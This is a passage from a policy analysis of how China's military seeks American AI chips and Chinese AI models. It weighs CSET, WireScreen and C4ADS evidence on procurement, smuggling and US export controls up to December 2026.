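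Their report argues for assessing the risk of each institution and relationship on evidence. They warn that blanket bans would end useful research and could isolate American scientists if allies did not join in. Some universities had already begun to cut ties. After a congressional committee reported in September 2024 on federally funded research that may have helped China's military, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. The award data includes 15 contracts for Shanghai Jiao Tong and seven for Tsinghua.

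The data support targeting in principle but also show how difficult it would be. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the Australian institute rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not assessed the other eight. A screening system based on those ratings would have missed some of the 22 not rated high or very high, while a ban on all 51 would also stop work in departments that have nothing to do with the PLA. Contract records could help identify which departments work for the PLA, because notices list the project and sometimes the institute that won it. But records disappear from the internet, as the RFPs did, so a government would have to collect them continuously.

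## Whether American chips strengthen the Chinese military

The PLA requests hardware as well as software in its procurement notices, and it names American chips in some of them. In an April 2026 CSET article, McFaul and Bresnick used the notices to answer a question then before Congress, whether access to advanced American compute would help the PLA develop and use military AI. They thought it would, because the PLA wants Chinese AI models trained on American chips and also tries to get the chips for itself.

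### Chip rules since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips and has refused such licences for China by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which were modified to stay within the limits, until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. In December 2025 the Trump administration partly reversed course by opening a way to license the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The government was to collect 25% of the sales.

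Beijing then kept most of the H200s out. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in its third quarter. It stopped shipping them in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

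That month the US government also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips. These companies had been using the chips in data centres abroad, which the controls on shipments did not clearly cover. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold in the regulators' unit of processing performance. This is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

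By early December three export-control bills were also close to passing. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt the same rules. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed on 3 December to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

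### Chinese models trained on American chips

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA seeks commercial Chinese models, many of which developers trained on American-designed chips. With fewer chips, they argue, the developers would make slower progress, and so would the PLA, because it relies on the developers' work.

The evidence for the first step is good. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system, built on a DeepSeek model, that would translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence, that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". There was also a request for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

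Other researchers found the same demand. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. It also found that defence companies had won PLA contracts to develop AI tools. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, found mentions of DeepSeek models in a dozen PLA tenders but could not verify all the documents Jamestown had seen.

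DeepSeek also fits the second step, since it trained its models on Nvidia chips. Bresnick (2026) adds in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance and Alibaba train theirs on American chips in other countries' data centres. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed into China. However, the Chinese company Zhipu has released a model trained on domestic chips.

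The third step is plausible because China makes too few good chips to replace American ones soon, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If Chinese laboratories did train on Blackwell chips, they got around the strictest controls. They may also save compute through distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories distilled American models, and treat this as another way American technology reaches the PLA. Distillation is also a reason to expect less from chip controls, since a laboratory that copies some of a rival's abilities needs fewer chips.

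The fourth step is the weakest. McFaul and Bresnick reason that commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's best models, so whatever slows the laboratories will eventually slow the PLA. But a model can't be withdrawn once its developer has released it for download. The PLA can keep using the versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen that it already has, and several tasks in the August 2025 request, such as translation and document drafting, don't need a better one. New controls can only affect later models, which probably matter more for harder work such as cyberattacks, where a more capable model could find weaknesses that an older one misses. Even there, the PLA's shortages of military data and trained operators, which the same researchers described in *Foreign Affairs*, may hold it back more than the quality of the model.

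### Chips the PLA seeks for itself

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, mostly for chips the buyer would install on its own premises. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s, which the United States does not allow into China. It wanted them for modelling how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with the help of two language models. A request from July 2025 was for a server with H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick thought it could be used to model weapons, among many other things.

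Some units preferred to rent computing power. In July 2024, one asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, or 10,000 processor cores running for about six weeks. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia's A100 chip or the older V100. The number of core hours doesn't show how many AI chips the unit would have used.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, has studied the same demand over a longer period, using more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific AI chip, according to its summary of the study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a computing cluster of 474 machines. The buyer, the National University of Defense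 Technology, has been on the Entity List since 2015.

WireScreen's records also show more clearly what some of the chips were for. In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Several units wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon, so that the purchase would look domestic.

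### Whether the chips arrived

None of these requests proves that a chip reached the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick say that their documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses American hardware, although one of their headings states that it "is acquiring advanced U.S. chips". WireScreen's announcement also goes further than its evidence. John Costello, who wrote the study, told The New York Times (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026) that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. But the article reports that the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, not the final delivery.

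Still, some of the chips probably arrived. Suppliers accepted contracts for them, and military buyers kept returning to the market for years, which they would have had little reason to do if nobody could deliver. Smuggling into China is also well established. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November 2026, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had followed the rules. Bresnick found no sign that American companies were supplying the PLA and thought distributors probably were.

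The controls made buying chips harder. After the 2022 and 2023 rules, an institute that builds supercomputers for the PLA failed to complete some purchases and had to advertise them again in another form. Costello estimated that the military took about a year to adapt. It lowered some technical requirements and bought through new intermediaries. WireScreen counted 374 firms in the supply network, from large listed companies to firms with a single employee. Renting is even harder to police, because the military sends its work to chips in a commercial data centre in China and customs officers have no shipment to stop. A PLA logistics force awarded one such contract, worth about $2.8 million, for time on a Chinese company's chips.

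### Nvidia's objections

Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. That is a reasonable prediction for a cautious army, and many PLA notices do require domestic technology. But the requests for H100s and A100s show that at least some units were willing to take the risk. A hidden flaw or remote shutdown is probably less dangerous in a laboratory that models infrared images than in a missile or a command post.

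Nvidia's other objection is that the PLA requested far fewer chips than advanced AI systems use. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that such systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. He called it "silly" to think that China's military relied on a small number of Nvidia chips.

Rizzo's comparison is a good one for training a leading model, for which sixteen chips would be trivial, but running a finished model takes far less hardware. The May 2025 request mentions a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, the model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory. Two H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold it, with some room left for the text it is processing. Sixteen chips could therefore run eight copies at once, which would be ample for a laboratory that wanted to use this model.

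Chip controls can do little about some models. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the same request is probably a version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own larger model. Meta trained the original Llama, so limits on chip exports to China would not have prevented its release.

Small orders can thus be useful to the PLA, but they are the easiest to smuggle or to fill with Chinese chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* found military-linked universities trying to obtain H200s through brokers or by renting, often in fairly small quantities. Even a control that let through only 1% of China's demand could leave enough for these buyers. Although the requests for chips are the more striking evidence, the case for limiting China's total supply of American chips therefore rests more on the commercial models than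 on the PLA's own purchases.

### China's own chips

Rizzo said that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its military, "with millions to spare". Bresnick disputes the broader claim that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is catching up with Nvidia. He cites reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors would produce. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The New York Times, expected Huawei to make millions of chips that year. The two estimates may be compatible, because the one Bresnick cites covers only the newest chips.

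Both sides could also be right about different users. If the PLA needed 20,000 AI chips, that would be less than 3% of the output Bresnick estimates. China's commercial laboratories need far more, and Huawei can't yet meet their demand. Chinese companies still depend on foreign firms for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. They make their AI chips on older equipment, using an inefficient process, but have made progress in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to handle large models.

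The PLA is already using some domestic hardware. Reuters found that PLA-affiliated organisations were seeking and using Huawei chips, and Jamestown found that some companies had won military contracts partly because their products ran on them. In 2020, by contrast, CSET researchers could not find any public PLA orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

Critics of the controls, including Huang, say the restrictions push China towards self-sufficiency and hand the Chinese market to Nvidia's rivals. Bresnick replies that Beijing decided to pursue self-sufficiency more than a decade ago and has since spent tens of billions of dollars on it. Chinese leaders know that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so he thinks temporarily relaxing the controls would not change their plans. It would only give Chinese companies better chips while the domestic industry developed.

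Events since he wrote in June 2026 mostly support him. Beijing had already told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and it kept refusing most H200s even though Washington was willing to license them. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing preferred to build demand for China's own chips. If American supply made Beijing complacent, it should have welcomed the H200s. But its refusal also weakens the argument that Washington's H200 decision was very dangerous, since few of the chips entered China. Bresnick's reply doesn't fully answer the critics, because controls could still speed up Chinese companies' move to Huawei even if government policy stayed the same.

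Bresnick calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time, and concedes that several military uses of AI, especially image recognition, do not necessarily need advanced chips.

### The cost of stricter controls

CSET has not always been so favourable to broad restrictions. In *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 policy brief, other CSET researchers examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state arms companies had awarded in 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips they could identify. They concluded that rules aimed at particular Chinese buyers would probably fail, because the PLA used many intermediaries and also bought finished systems from universities and private companies that were free to import the chips. WireScreen's count of 374 suppliers suggests that they were right.

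The 2022 brief also warned that an embargo on AI chips would alienate American partners in the region and endanger the US semiconductor industry in the long term. It suggested controls, supported by allies, based on what a chip can do regardless of who buys it. The October 2022 rules took much the same approach. McFaul and Bresnick's position is therefore less of a reversal than it first appears, since a limit on the most powerful chips is not an embargo on all AI chips. But the tone is very different, because the 2022 brief said there were too many unknowns to answer the question confidently, while McFaul and Bresnick concluded that inaction "risks far graver consequences" than the costs to industry. They did not estimate those costs or assess any particular bill.

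The bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on rented access could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia said that demand from other customers would make up for it. If so, the commercial part of the 2022 warning is now much weaker, at least while chips are scarce. The warning about allies remains strong. China provides about 20% of the revenue of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with American ones. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but its sponsors softened it in negotiations, and ASML would instead need American permission.
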